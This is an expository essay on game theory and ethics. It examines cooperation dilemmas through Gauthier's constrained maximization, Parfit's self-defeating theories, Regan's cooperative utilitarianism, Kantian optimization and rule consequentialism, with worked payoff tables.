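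This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the rationality of honesty depend on how good people are at lying. The condition on *p* and *q* already allows for pretenders, since a more convincing egoist has a higher *q*. Gauthier expected cooperators to get better at judging others and at showing that they are cooperators, because they gain so much from cooperating. But egoists also have a reason to get better at pretending, since in the two-person game an egoist who fools a constrained maximizer gains 2, while the victim loses only 1. Gauthier's argument also gives a gifted liar, the person we would most like a moral theory to persuade, no reason to become honest.

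Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, raises the opposite worry, that constrained maximization has no advantage even if people can read one another perfectly. If each soldier at the mountain pass knows that the other will stay if and only if he does, staying gets him 2 and fleeing gets him 1, so a straightforward maximizer would stay. If the soldiers' choices have no such connection, a constrained maximizer has no grounds for expecting the other to stay and would flee, as a straightforward maximizer would. Haji concludes that the two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in both cases.

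This would be right if people could read only one another's immediate choices, but Hume's farmers choose on different days. The neighbour has to judge the first farmer's character today because he can't take back his help tomorrow. If he can recognise a disposition to cooperate that will last after he has helped, he will help a constrained maximizer but not a straightforward one, so the two dispositions will lead to different results. Recognising such a disposition is harder than noticing that somebody is nervous.

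Where choices are visible, the theory of rationality may not need to change. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) try to explain why people cooperate in one-off experiments. Game theorists usually assume that a player can switch to defecting without affecting what the others do. Capraro and Halpern drop that assumption, so a player may think the others will notice the switch and respond. Cooperating can then have the best expected payoff for an ordinary maximizer. But this explanation does not give the first farmer a reason to keep his word, because by then his neighbour has nothing left to decide.

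### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose Gauthier is right that people do better as constrained maximizers. The first farmer still has to decide the next morning whether to help, and he would do better by staying at home. He may agree that it was rational to become the sort of person who helps and still ask why it is rational to help now.

Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) divides Gauthier's answer into two steps, first that people should accept constrained maximization as their theory of rational conduct, and then that this theory is correct. Gauthier wrote that if people's dispositions to choose are rational, "then surely one's choices are also rational". Haji objects that this asserts what Gauthier needs to prove. A straightforward maximizer who considers becoming a constrained one knows that he will later have to do things he now regards as irrational. Haji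 asks why it should be more rational to maximize once, when choosing a disposition, than to maximize on every occasion.

Derek Parfit had already given examples in which the second step seems to fail. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begs the robber to go ahead, and the robber sees that threats are useless. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit thought that the man's actions under its influence were irrational.

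Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Gauthier's theory. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb that would destroy the island and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. But the bomber has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Becoming a person who ignores threats was rational, so if rational dispositions always lead to rational acts, it is also rational to refuse the coconut and die. Parfit thought this was absurd. He returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) because Gauthier had not been convinced.

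Parfit also argued that a theory of rationality cannot support a rival theory by implying that people should adopt it. Suppose the ordinary theory implies that people should become constrained maximizers. If the ordinary theory is true, constrained maximization is false, because the two contradict each other. If the ordinary theory is false, this implication is no evidence for constrained maximization.

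Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the ordinary theory may be correct for choices made in fixed circumstances, as Gauthier believed. The two theories agree about those choices. Someone deciding how to conduct himself may be in fixed circumstances, since he is not yet dealing with anybody. He can therefore use the ordinary theory to choose constrained maximization without assuming that it is right about everything.

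Dean also distinguishes the aim of a theory of rationality, which is to do as well as possible by one's own standards, from the policy that best serves that aim. An act is rational if it follows that policy. He thinks Gauthier's defenders should say this instead of claiming that acts inherit their rationality from an earlier decision to acquire a disposition. On this view, the first farmer should help because helping is part of the policy that best serves his aims, whether or not he ever chose his character.

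The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh objected that once a constrained maximizer has secured a partner's cooperation, they would do better to become a straightforward maximizer again. Dean answers that constrained maximization was designed for exactly this situation, so it can hardly become the wrong policy when the situation arises. A policy of switching back at the last moment would also be worse from the start, because people who could see it coming would not cooperate.

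Dean's reply is better for promises, but it does not remove the absurdity of dying for a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted conclusions of this kind and argued that it can be rational to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he argued more narrowly that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves a person better off than if they had never adopted it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help gets 2, but would have got 1 if he had never been willing to return it, so he should help. The islander who ignores the threat dies, but would have lived if he had never decided to ignore threats, so he may hand over the coconut.

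This seems the most defensible version of Gauthier's position, because it explains why keeping a promise differs from carrying out a threat. But a straightforward maximizer can ask why it matters what would have happened under a different plan. His neighbour has already helped, and his choice now is between 3 and 2. Gauthier can reply that people who reason this way do worse over their lives, which is true if others can tell how they reason, but he cannot say that this farmer will do worse this morning.

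### Exploiting people who always cooperate

Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, including people who would cooperate whatever others do. Haji notes that the philosopher Peter Danielson preferred a disposition he called reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with people whose own cooperation depends on it. The table gives the payoffs in the two-person game if everyone is transparent. Each row shows what one type of person gets from meeting each of the others.

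| | Unconditional cooperator | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reciprocal cooperators do at least as well as constrained maximizers against everyone, and better against unconditional cooperators. If rational people adopt the disposition that serves them best, they should exploit the most trusting people they meet, which few of us would call moral.

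Gauthier has an answer in his theory of bargaining, which holds that moral principles have to be ones every rational person would accept. Nobody would agree to be a permanent victim. But this appeals to fairness, and his argument for constrained maximization was supposed to persuade someone who cares only about advantage. In this table, that person gains nothing by sparing the unconditional cooperator. The practical damage may be small, because very few people in the experiments gave unconditionally, and those who did would have a reason to become more careful. Once they had, reciprocal cooperators and constrained maximizers would do equally well.

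The ten-person fund creates a different difficulty because its members cannot keep its benefits from anyone. Suppose nine of them are constrained maximizers and everyone can see that the tenth is an egoist. If the nine contribute without him, each of them gains $4 and he gains $9, which is $4 more than he would have gained by contributing too. In the two-person game, people can refuse to cooperate with an egoist they recognise, but here they would have to give up the fund to do so. He loses by being an egoist only if the other nine refuse to contribute unless everybody does, and refusing costs each of them $4. It is unclear what they should do under Gauthier's definition, since that depends on whether an arrangement with one free rider in ten is close enough to fair. His argument is therefore more convincing for agreements between two people than for clean air or honest taxpaying, which he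 also wanted it to cover.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen tried to reach a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) by thinking about how people carry out plans. Many theorists think a rational person should predict what they will want to do later and adopt only plans they will then want to carry out. McClennen called this *sophisticated* choice. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan with the best results and carries it out, even if another option would later look better considered on its own.

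If the first farmer is a sophisticated chooser, he knows that tomorrow he will prefer to stay at home, so he cannot sincerely offer to return the help. He could pay someone to hold a deposit that he forfeits if he breaks his word. If this costs him 0.5, he ends up with 1.5. A resolute farmer whose neighbour trusts him makes the promise, keeps it and gets 2. McClennen thought it strange to call the sophisticated farmer more rational, since he pays to prevent himself from doing something that the resolute farmer simply doesn't do.

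McClennen's approach differs from Gauthier's, in which a person first chooses a disposition on egoistic grounds and then has to live with it. Resolute choosers treat having a good plan as a reason to follow it, so they do not need to change their character or bind themselves in advance. Many people seem to treat their plans this way when they save money or diet, but those plans involve only one person. The farmer's neighbour still has to be able to tell whether the farmer is resolute or merely sounds it, so McClennen's approach, like Gauthier's, works only if people can read one another.

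Critics have also asked why a past plan should give a person any reason to act once it no longer serves their aims. Haji rejects both McClennen's and Gauthier's solutions, and concludes that people may sometimes have to act either immorally or irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found many cases in which keeping such a commitment serves neither a person's short-term nor their long-term interests. It describes this approach as less influential than those that rely on conscience or reputation, despite careful replies from its defenders.

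Philosophers who use game theory now pay more attention to social norms. Cristina Bicchieri argued in 2006 that people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and think enough others expect the same of them. When these expectations are widespread, cooperating can become each person's best choice, partly because people expect sanctions if they defect. Like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, such people cooperate on the condition that others do. But they can rely on how people in their community usually behave instead of judging the character of a stranger they will meet only once.

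## Testing a theory by what happens when everyone follows it

Gauthier and McClennen tried to show that people do better for themselves by being willing to cooperate. We can also judge a moral theory by how things go when everyone follows it, even if some people could do better for themselves by breaking its rules. The two tests can give opposite results, as in the ten-person fund, where each member does best by keeping the money but the group does worst if everyone keeps it.

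### Theories that defeat their own aims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described theories by the aims they give people. Egoism, for example, gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. He called a theory *directly individually self-defeating* if anyone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than they otherwise would have. He called it *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each of them is certain to achieve those aims less well than if none of them had done so.

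Egoism cannot be individually self-defeating in this sense, because following it successfully means doing what is best for oneself. *Being* an egoist can be bad for a person, as Gauthier argued, but then the harm comes from the person's character, not their acts. However, egoism is collectively self-defeating in any prisoner's dilemma. Ten successful egoists get nothing from the fund, while ten people who ignored egoism and contributed would get $5 each.

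Parfit imagined an argument between two such groups. The contributors say that they do better than the egoists even in self-interested terms. The egoists answer that each contributor is still giving up money, and is better off only because the other contributors do the same. They say their own misfortune is that "in our group, there are no fools".

He thought the egoists were right that their theory does not fail by its own standards. A theory is universal if it applies to everyone, and collective if it claims to succeed for the group. Kant's ethics is both, because it requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Egoism is universal but not collective. Egoists who had to choose what schools should teach would vote for some version of morality, since each of them would gain from living among moral people. This would not contradict egoism, which answers the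 question "What should I do?" rather than "What should we all do?"

But this reply makes it harder for egoists to defend themselves against people who care only about their present aims. Those people can end up achieving less at every stage of their lives, as Parfit said he did by never being tidy. Egoists may object that the present-aim theory defeats itself over a lifetime. But if egoists can reply that egoism is only about what is rational for each person, these people can reply just as well that their theory is only about what is rational at each moment.

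### Parents who put their own children first

Most people believe they owe more to their own children, friends or patients than to strangers. Parfit argued that this makes ordinary morality, which he called Common-Sense Morality, collectively self-defeating too. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can give either their own child a benefit worth 1 or the other's child a benefit worth 2. If both put their own child first, each child gets 1. If both help the other's child, each child gets 2. If only one parent puts their own child first, that child gets 3 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the two-person game, though neither parent is selfish.

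Cases with only two parents are unlikely, but cases with many are common. Poor fishermen who each catch as much as they can for their families may leave all their children hungrier than if everyone had caught less. The fund works the same way if its ten members are parents and the money buys something their children share. Each parent can keep the $5 and spend it on their own child, but if all ten do this, all ten children end up with less.

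This is a more serious problem for a moral theory than for egoism. Parfit thought that if there is any situation in which a moral theory should not be self-defeating, it is when everyone successfully follows it. None of the parents has made a mistake or broken a rule, yet their children are worse off, which is what each parent was trying to prevent. Someone might say that the parents should still put their own children first, because it would be wrong not to. Parfit replied that this assumes the theory is right, which is the point in dispute. He also denied that he was assuming consequentialism.

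Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, rejects the claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. One could defend common-sense morality with the egoist's reply, that it is about what each parent owes their own child and was never meant to produce the best result for all children. This defence is more convincing if it matters that the benefit comes from the parent, as it may with affection or teaching. But the problem can arise even then, since each parent might have to choose between keeping an hour to spend with their own child and giving the other parent two hours to spend with theirs.

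Parfit's solution was to revise common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases, everyone should ideally do what would best achieve all the parents' aims, which means contributing. If some parents will not, each of the others should contribute if they believe there will be enough contributors for the scheme to benefit the contributors' own children. In the fund, six contributors are enough, including the parent who is deciding. The second part of the revision is therefore the same as the rule "contribute if at least five others do", which all ten parents can follow even if none of them contributes.

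The revision also has a limit that Parfit accepted. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If they both save their own, two children live, and if they both save the other's, six do. Parents who love their children may find it impossible to let one of them die to save the other family's children. Parfit thought people should go on loving their children even if fewer children survive as a result, but that such love is compatible with paying for most public goods.

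### Doing right and getting a poor result

Egoism and common-sense morality defeat themselves because they give different people different aims. Act utilitarianism gives everyone the same aim of producing the best results overall, so it can't be self-defeating in Parfit's sense. If a group's acts together produce the best possible result, nobody in the group could have improved it by acting differently, so they have all followed the theory. In the fund, act utilitarians will produce the best result whatever they expect of one another, because each $5 contribution creates $10 of benefit.

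But everyone in a group can follow act utilitarianism and still get a poor result. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence what the other does. The table gives the total value of each result for everyone.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

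If both push, both have done what act utilitarianism requires, since either would have reduced the total from 10 to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, both have also done what it requires, since either would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone, yet the total is 4 short of the best result. Regan calls act utilitarianism indeterminate because, when everyone follows it, the best result is always possible but not guaranteed.

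The version of the fund that pays out nothing unless at least eight people contribute has the same problem. Ten act utilitarians might all pay and gain $50 between them, or all keep their money and gain nothing. By their theory, they would be acting rightly in both cases, because no one person could improve either result by acting differently.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that sensible, well-meaning people would reach the best result anyway, by acting as though they had agreed on it. Regan accepted that it is obvious what Whiff and Poof should do, but pointed out that act utilitarianism doesn't explain why. Under that theory, each person should do whatever is best given the other's choice, so if Poof does not push, for whatever reason, Whiff should not push either.

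Regan uses another pair of buttons to argue that two people in identical positions need not have the same duty. The total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, the best they can do is push, but the best result requires them to act differently. In this case act utilitarianism does guarantee the best result.

Peter Singer and others suggested a different response, in which someone who takes part in a group effort counts a share of what the group achieves as a result of their own act. In Regan's example, a benefit worth 50 requires sixty people, fifty-nine are already taking part, and Jones could do something else worth 1. His share of the benefit would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so on this view he should do something else, and the group would lose the 50. And if far more people are helping than necessary, a large enough benefit will give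 someone a reason to join in even though joining adds nothing.

People who think about their options together can avoid the trap, because two people who ask what *we* should do will both push. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, concludes from this kind of reasoning that act utilitarianism cannot be a complete account of moral reasons, even if utilitarians are right about what matters. Act utilitarians often say that other principles are rules of thumb for finding the acts their theory recommends. Hayward thinks this reply fails here, because people who see their options collectively can have better results available to them than strict act utilitarians do.

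### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Regan thought that utilitarians want two things from their theory. Anyone who follows it should get the best results that person can, given what other people do, and everybody should get the best results possible if they all follow it. Act utilitarianism achieves only the first. The rule "push, whatever the other person does" achieves only the second, because someone who follows it gets 0 if the other person does not push.

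Donald Regan looked for a theory that was "adaptable", meaning that the people who follow it, however many there are, together get the best results they can given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory of the usual kind, which only specifies which acts people should do, can be adaptable.

In the button example, if Poof does not push, Whiff gets 6 by not pushing and 0 by pushing, so under an adaptable theory Whiff is right not to push. For the same reason, Poof is right not to push if Whiff does not. If neither pushes, both have followed the theory, but they get 6 when they could have had 10.

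Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, therefore specifies how to decide as well as what to do. Each person should first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, the best plan is for both to push. If neither pushes, they cannot both have followed the theory.

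The theory treats defectors as part of the circumstances. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* describes a case in which Poof will not cooperate and has decided for reasons of his own not to push. Whiff should find this out and not push either, which secures the outcome worth 6. Whiff has followed the theory and Poof has not, even though they did the same thing. If the cooperators could change a defector's behaviour, they should take that into account too.

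This is a better guide for the altered fund than "always contribute" or "contribute if enough others do". If at least eight of the ten are cooperators, they will all pay, and cannot satisfy the theory by waiting for one another. If only three are cooperators and the other seven will not pay, the three will keep their money. But the theory does not protect its followers from exploitation. In the original fund, a single cooperator among nine defectors should still pay, because the others gain more than the cooperator loses.

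One difficulty is that Whiff has to know whether Poof is cooperating, which may depend on whether Poof thinks Whiff is. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed a similar, earlier suggestion by Roy Harrod as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues that it is neither. He admits that his definition of adaptability ignores any effects of how people reach a decision, but he thinks this weakens his case only slightly. In practice, finding out who is cooperating may be the hardest part, as it was for Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

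### Whether doing right has to add up to the best result

In 1980 the philosopher Fred Feldman examined an idea much like Regan's second hope, under the name "the principle of moral harmony". It says, roughly, that if everyone in a group does what they ought to do, the group will get the best results it could. Feldman rejected the principle, and there are good reasons to reject it as a test for every moral theory.

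First, the principle implies that whenever a group falls short of the best result, someone in it has failed to do what they ought. That is hard to believe of two strangers who cannot communicate and who each have good evidence that the other will not push. They have been unlucky or badly informed. Regan's theory does imply that at least one of them failed to do what it requires, but he was describing what people ought to do given the facts, not what we should blame them for.

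The principle also assumes that the point of morality is to produce good results. Someone who thinks the father in Suikkanen's example should keep his promise to his two children already believes that doing right can lead to less happiness, so showing that the same can happen when a whole group keeps its promises will not change that person's mind. Passing the test also does not guarantee good advice, since "push, whatever the other person does" passes it.

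A more modest demand is that people should not have to disobey a theory to achieve the aims it gives them. Act utilitarianism meets this demand, because Whiff and Poof can get 10 without either doing wrong. If Parfit is right, common-sense morality does not meet it, because the parents can do best for their children only by doing what they now think wrong. This demand is easier to accept than moral harmony, because it judges a theory by its own aims.

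### Choosing what everyone should do

Kantian optimization, developed by the economist John Roemer, is another way for people to reach good results together. In its simplest form, a person chooses the action that would be best for them if everyone took it. In the two-person game, a player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so a Kantian player cooperates. Istrate (2020) notes in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* that Roemer himself recognized that the connection with Kant's ideas is loose. Roemer's Kantian players still care about their own payoffs, but they compare different possibilities than an egoist does.

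Suppose members of the original fund can give any amount up to $5. If all ten give *x* dollars, the fund takes in 10*x*, and each member gets a benefit of 2*x* and so ends up *x* dollars better off. A Kantian member will want everyone to give the full $5, and so gives $5. If all ten reason this way, each gains $5.

The calculation leaves out how many others will really contribute, so Kantians, like any contributors, lose money if fewer than five people pay. A group of Kantians does as well as possible, but a Kantian in a group of egoists does worse than everyone else in it.

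The philosopher Jon Elster objected that Kantian optimization involves magical thinking, because people act as if they could control choices that are not up to them. Istrate replies that he is describing how people reason, not recommending it. Someone who does recommend it could say that people ask "What if everyone did this?" to test whether an action is fair, not to predict what others will do, so the question involves no false belief. They would still have to explain why a person should act on the answer while knowing that others won't.

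Another difficulty is deciding what counts as doing the same thing. In Regan's second case, the total is 4 if exactly one person pushes, but Kantians who imagine everyone taking the same action will both push and get 3. If each can instead push with a probability of 0.8, the average total rises to 3.2. Istrate suggests that Kantians in such situations could follow the same procedure instead of taking the same action, such as tossing a shared coin to decide who does what. That would get them the full 4, but they need some way to share the coin toss. He doubts that any general version of Kantian reasoning would be usable in practice.

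### People who are partly Kantian

Most people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly Kantian. In *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, Kordonis (2016) considers people who imagine that only some of the others will act as they do. A member of the fund who imagines five others contributing too will see a gain of $1 from contributing, while one who imagines only three others will see a loss.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study a similar type they call *Homo moralis*. These people choose as if each other person would copy them with probability κ (kappa) and otherwise act as they actually do. κ is their degree of morality, from 0 for an egoist to 1 for a full Kantian. In the two-person game, such a person cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. In the fund, a contribution brings its giver $1 directly and, on this reasoning, another $9κ from the members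 who copy it, so it seems worth the $5 if κ is at least 4/9.

People like this can escape the trap that catches act utilitarians. Suppose Poof is not pushing, and Whiff cares about the total. Whiff values not pushing at 6 and pushing at 10κ, so he will push if κ is above 0.6. If Poof reasons in the same way, both will push and the total will be 10. No amount of altruism helps here, because pushing alone is bad for everybody. But if only Whiff is Kantian, he will push alone and the total will be 0. Alger and Weibull similarly find that one moralist among egoists can make a group coordinate less well.

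Morality can also make cooperation harder in repeated games. Suppose two people cooperate until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. The threat of permanent defection works only if they are willing to carry it out. The table uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10 for betraying a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed. The first two columns of results show what each type prefers to do in a single round.

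| Degree of morality (κ) | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Can the threat sustain cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect (10 against 6) | Defect (2 against 0) | Yes, if the chance of another round is at least 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Defect (8.4 against 6) | Defect (2 against 1.2) | Yes, if the chance is at least 0.375 |
| 0.4 | Defect (6.8 against 6) | Cooperate (2.4 against 2) | No |
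| 0.6 | Cooperate (6 against 5.2) | Cooperate (3.6 against 2) | Not needed |

People with a little morality cooperate more easily than egoists, and people with a lot of it cooperate anyway. Those in the middle, with κ between 1/3 and 1/2, have trouble cooperating. They are selfish enough to betray a cooperator but too moral to keep punishing a defector, so neither player has reason to fear the other. With these payoffs, altruists have the same problem over a wider range.

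The problem disappears with the payoffs of the two-person game, because both relevant thresholds are 1/2. Alger and Weibull also considered only this one form of punishment, and people who are reluctant to defect forever might use a milder one. Still, their result shows that making people somewhat more moral does not always bring them closer to the outcome they would reach if they were fully moral.

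### Kantians with unequal resources

The fund's members all have the same amount to give and gain equally from it. When people differ, Roemer uses a more general definition. An outcome is a *Kantian equilibrium* if nobody would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same proportion. Under fairly general conditions, such an outcome is Pareto-optimal. But much depends on which actions people imagine scaling.

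Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, study two people who each divide their money between private spending and a public good. Suppose the poorer person has 10 and the richer has 20. In the model, each person's well-being equals the size of the public good multiplied by that person's private spending.

| How they decide | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Poorer's score | Richer's score |
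|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for themselves | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Kantian, scaling contributions | 5 | 10 | 75 | 150 |
| Kantian, scaling private spending equally shared | 2.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

When people think about scaling contributions, each gives half of what they have. The richer person does better than among egoists, but in this model the poorer one does too only if the richer one has less than 1.25 times as much. If the ratio is slightly higher, the richer person can make the change worthwhile for both by first giving the poorer one some money.

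If the two people imagine scaling private spending instead, they can reach an outcome that is better for both than egoism. But the richer person prefers to scale contributions and the poorer one prefers to scale spending, and each can say they are asking everyone to do the same thing. Scaling spending also allows many divisions between them, so they would still have to agree on one. Sloev and Lianos assume that people will keep to whatever they agree, so these problems would remain even if nobody defected.

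Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that, in a broad class of games, Kantian reasoning can lead to any Pareto-optimal outcome in which everyone does something, if the group first sets the right minimum for each person's action. In the example above, suppose the richer person must give at least 10 and the poorer person has no minimum. If they apply Kantian reasoning only to what they give above these minimums, each gives 2.5 more, and they reach the equal outcome in the last row of the table.

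The result is useful to anyone designing a system of contributions, because it means they need not give up fairness to get efficiency. But people cannot work out which outcome is fair by Kantian reasoning alone. That depends mostly on the minimums, which someone has to choose. A very unequal arrangement can pass the same test, even when everyone sincerely asks what they would want if all acted the same way.

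### A society of altruists

Another proposal is that people should do whatever is best for the others. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study outcomes in which the others' choices together give each person the best result possible, given that person's own choice. Game theorists call this a Berge equilibrium. In the two-person game, each player gives the other 2 instead of 0 by cooperating, so both cooperate. Members of the fund would all contribute for the same reason.

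But people need institutions as well as good behaviour in particular games. A planner may want to choose outcomes by some rule, such as a voting rule, without knowing what people prefer. The planner then has to design a procedure whose equilibria always match what the rule would choose. A rule is efficient if it never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers some other. Savva and colleagues prove that, if people may rank the outcomes in any order, the only efficient rules that work for strategic altruists are dictatorial, meaning that they always give one particular person their favourite outcome.

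With three or more self-interested people, some efficient rules work without being dictatorial. One of them lets a particular person choose who will make the decision. Savva and colleagues show that every rule that works for strategic altruists also works for egoists, but some rules that work for egoists fail for strategic altruists. They call this loss of workable rules the "altruism tax". It arises partly because a planner can often tell which egoist has departed from an agreed report and arrange the outcome accordingly, but cannot tell which strategic altruist has departed from what.

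The proof covers only one form of altruism, in which people serve others' preferences whatever those are, and it requires the procedure to work for every possible set of preferences. It therefore does not show that kindness makes government impossible. Real altruists also care about themselves, and planners usually know something about what people want. Kantian reasoning may do better, since Roemer found that it can produce efficient results without a dictator in economies where people work and share what they produce. Savva and colleagues leave open whether it can produce efficient results without a dictator when people may have any preferences.

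## Testing a theory by what happens when only some follow it

In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit used the pacifist rule "Never use violence" to illustrate the danger of following good rules among people who break them. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would attack anyone, and few rules could have better results. But some people are violent, and the rule forbids fighting off a murderer, even to protect a child. Parfit called this the ideal-world objection. It applies to any theory that selects rules by what would happen if everyone followed them and requires people to follow those rules even when many others do not.

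One answer is to write an exception into the rule: "Never use violence, unless someone else is violent, in which case defend yourself and others." This is much better advice. But if everyone followed it, nobody would be violent and the exception would never apply. The results would be exactly as good as under pacifism, so a theory that judges rules only by the results of full compliance gives us no reason to prefer the rule with the exception.

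Parfit pointed out that the words after "in which case" make no difference if everyone follows the rule. Even a rule that ended "kill as many people as you can" would then produce a peaceful world, so simple rule consequentialism permits people to follow it in the actual world.

Podgorski (2018), in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, considers several ways of breaking such ties, and none works. If people must do only what all the best rules agree on, the theory gives no guidance about violent people, because the tied rules disagree about them. If people must follow whichever tied rule is closest to conventional morality, they would have a duty to kill as many people as they could if conventional morality contained the murderous rule. If they must follow whichever tied rule would be best in the circumstances, they have to do whatever has the best results as soon as anyone breaks the original rule. Since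 somebody always does, this is act consequentialism in practice.

Judging rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them does not solve the problem either. If everyone accepted pacifism, violence would be very rare, and a simple ban is easier to teach than a ban with exceptions. Pacifism might therefore be judged better than the more sensible rule.

### Kant and the murderer at the door

Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims, or personal principles, that they could at the same time will everyone to act on. Parfit objected that this formula, too, sometimes requires people to do things that turn out very badly because others are not doing the same. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold 2024) lists the formula among the influential theories that the objection threatens, along with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks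 principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Kant's treatment of lying is the best-known example. If everyone lied whenever it suited them, nobody would believe anyone, and lying would be useless. In a 1797 essay, Kant wrote that he thought it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. If everyone did what Kant required, there would be no murderers to lie to, and the duty of honesty would be much easier to accept.

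Christine Korsgaard replied in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's formula permits this lie. She understands the formula as a test of whether a maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. A murderer at the door does not usually say what he wants, so he assumes that the person who answers takes him for an ordinary visitor. Even if everyone lied to murderers to protect their victims, and he knew it, he would expect the truth and the lie would still work. The argument fails if he is open about his purpose, because he would then have no reason to believe the answer. The householder could still refuse to answer.

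Korsgaard did not think this settled the matter, because another of Kant's formulas seems to forbid the lie. It requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, and people cannot agree to be deceived. She suggested that this formula of humanity describes how people should live with others who do the same, while the formula of universal law sets a minimum that holds however badly others behave. Someone dealing with a murderer may fall back on the minimum.

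This is a good reply, because it gives people guidance for dealing with wrongdoers instead of assuming that there are none. But it depends on the formula of universal law being a sound minimum, and conditional rules can get around that formula too. Suppose someone's maxim is to be peaceful until attacked, and then to kill as many people as possible. If everyone shared this maxim, nobody would attack, so the person would not defeat their own purpose. Kantians would have to rely on the formula of humanity to rule the maxim out, but Korsgaard allows people to set that formula aside when dealing with evil.

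### Allowing for people who reject the rules

Most rule consequentialists now select moral codes, or sets of rules, on the assumption that some people will reject them. They disagree about how many people to assume will do so, and this can change which code they select. In *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, Tobia draws a graph in which each proposal leads to a different code. The invented figures below show the same effect. Each is the total value of a code when a given share of people accept it.

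| Share who accept the code | Code A | Code B | Code C | Code D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| 70% | 20 | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| **Average** | 36 | 48 | 70 | 56 |

Someone who considers only full acceptance will choose Code A. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), chose the code with the best expected results if 90 per cent of people in each new generation accepted it, so he would choose Code B. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain that he wanted a rate high enough to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough to make partial compliance a serious problem. If a tenth of people reject the code, rules for dealing with violence are worth the effort of teaching, and a rule that allows self-defence has better expected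 results than pacifism.

The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that nothing so important should depend on an arbitrary figure, since 90 per cent has no clear advantage over 88 or 75. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the arbitrariness matters little if the resulting rules are plausible. But a code that works well at 90 per cent acceptance can work badly when far fewer people accept it. In the altered fund, which pays out nothing unless at least eight people contribute, the rule "contribute" does very well at 90 per cent, because the nine contributors gain $4 each and the one defector gains $9. If only three members accept the rule, each of them loses $5.

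Hooker's code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, though it limits how much a person must sacrifice over a lifetime. The rule would allow people to fight off a murderer, for example. In one of Ridge's examples, trying to convert other people to good moral rules would be overbearing if 90 per cent already accepted them, but might be a duty if only 60 per cent did. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the rules about preventing disasters and doing good for others would require people to try in the second society.

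But losing $15 between three people is not a disaster. Holly Smith (2010) points out in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that critics can always replace a disaster with a smaller harm. Hooker can't call every loss a disaster, because then his code would require people to do whatever has the best results. She thinks he also needs conditional rules, such as "do not make a costly contribution if too few others are contributing for it to help".

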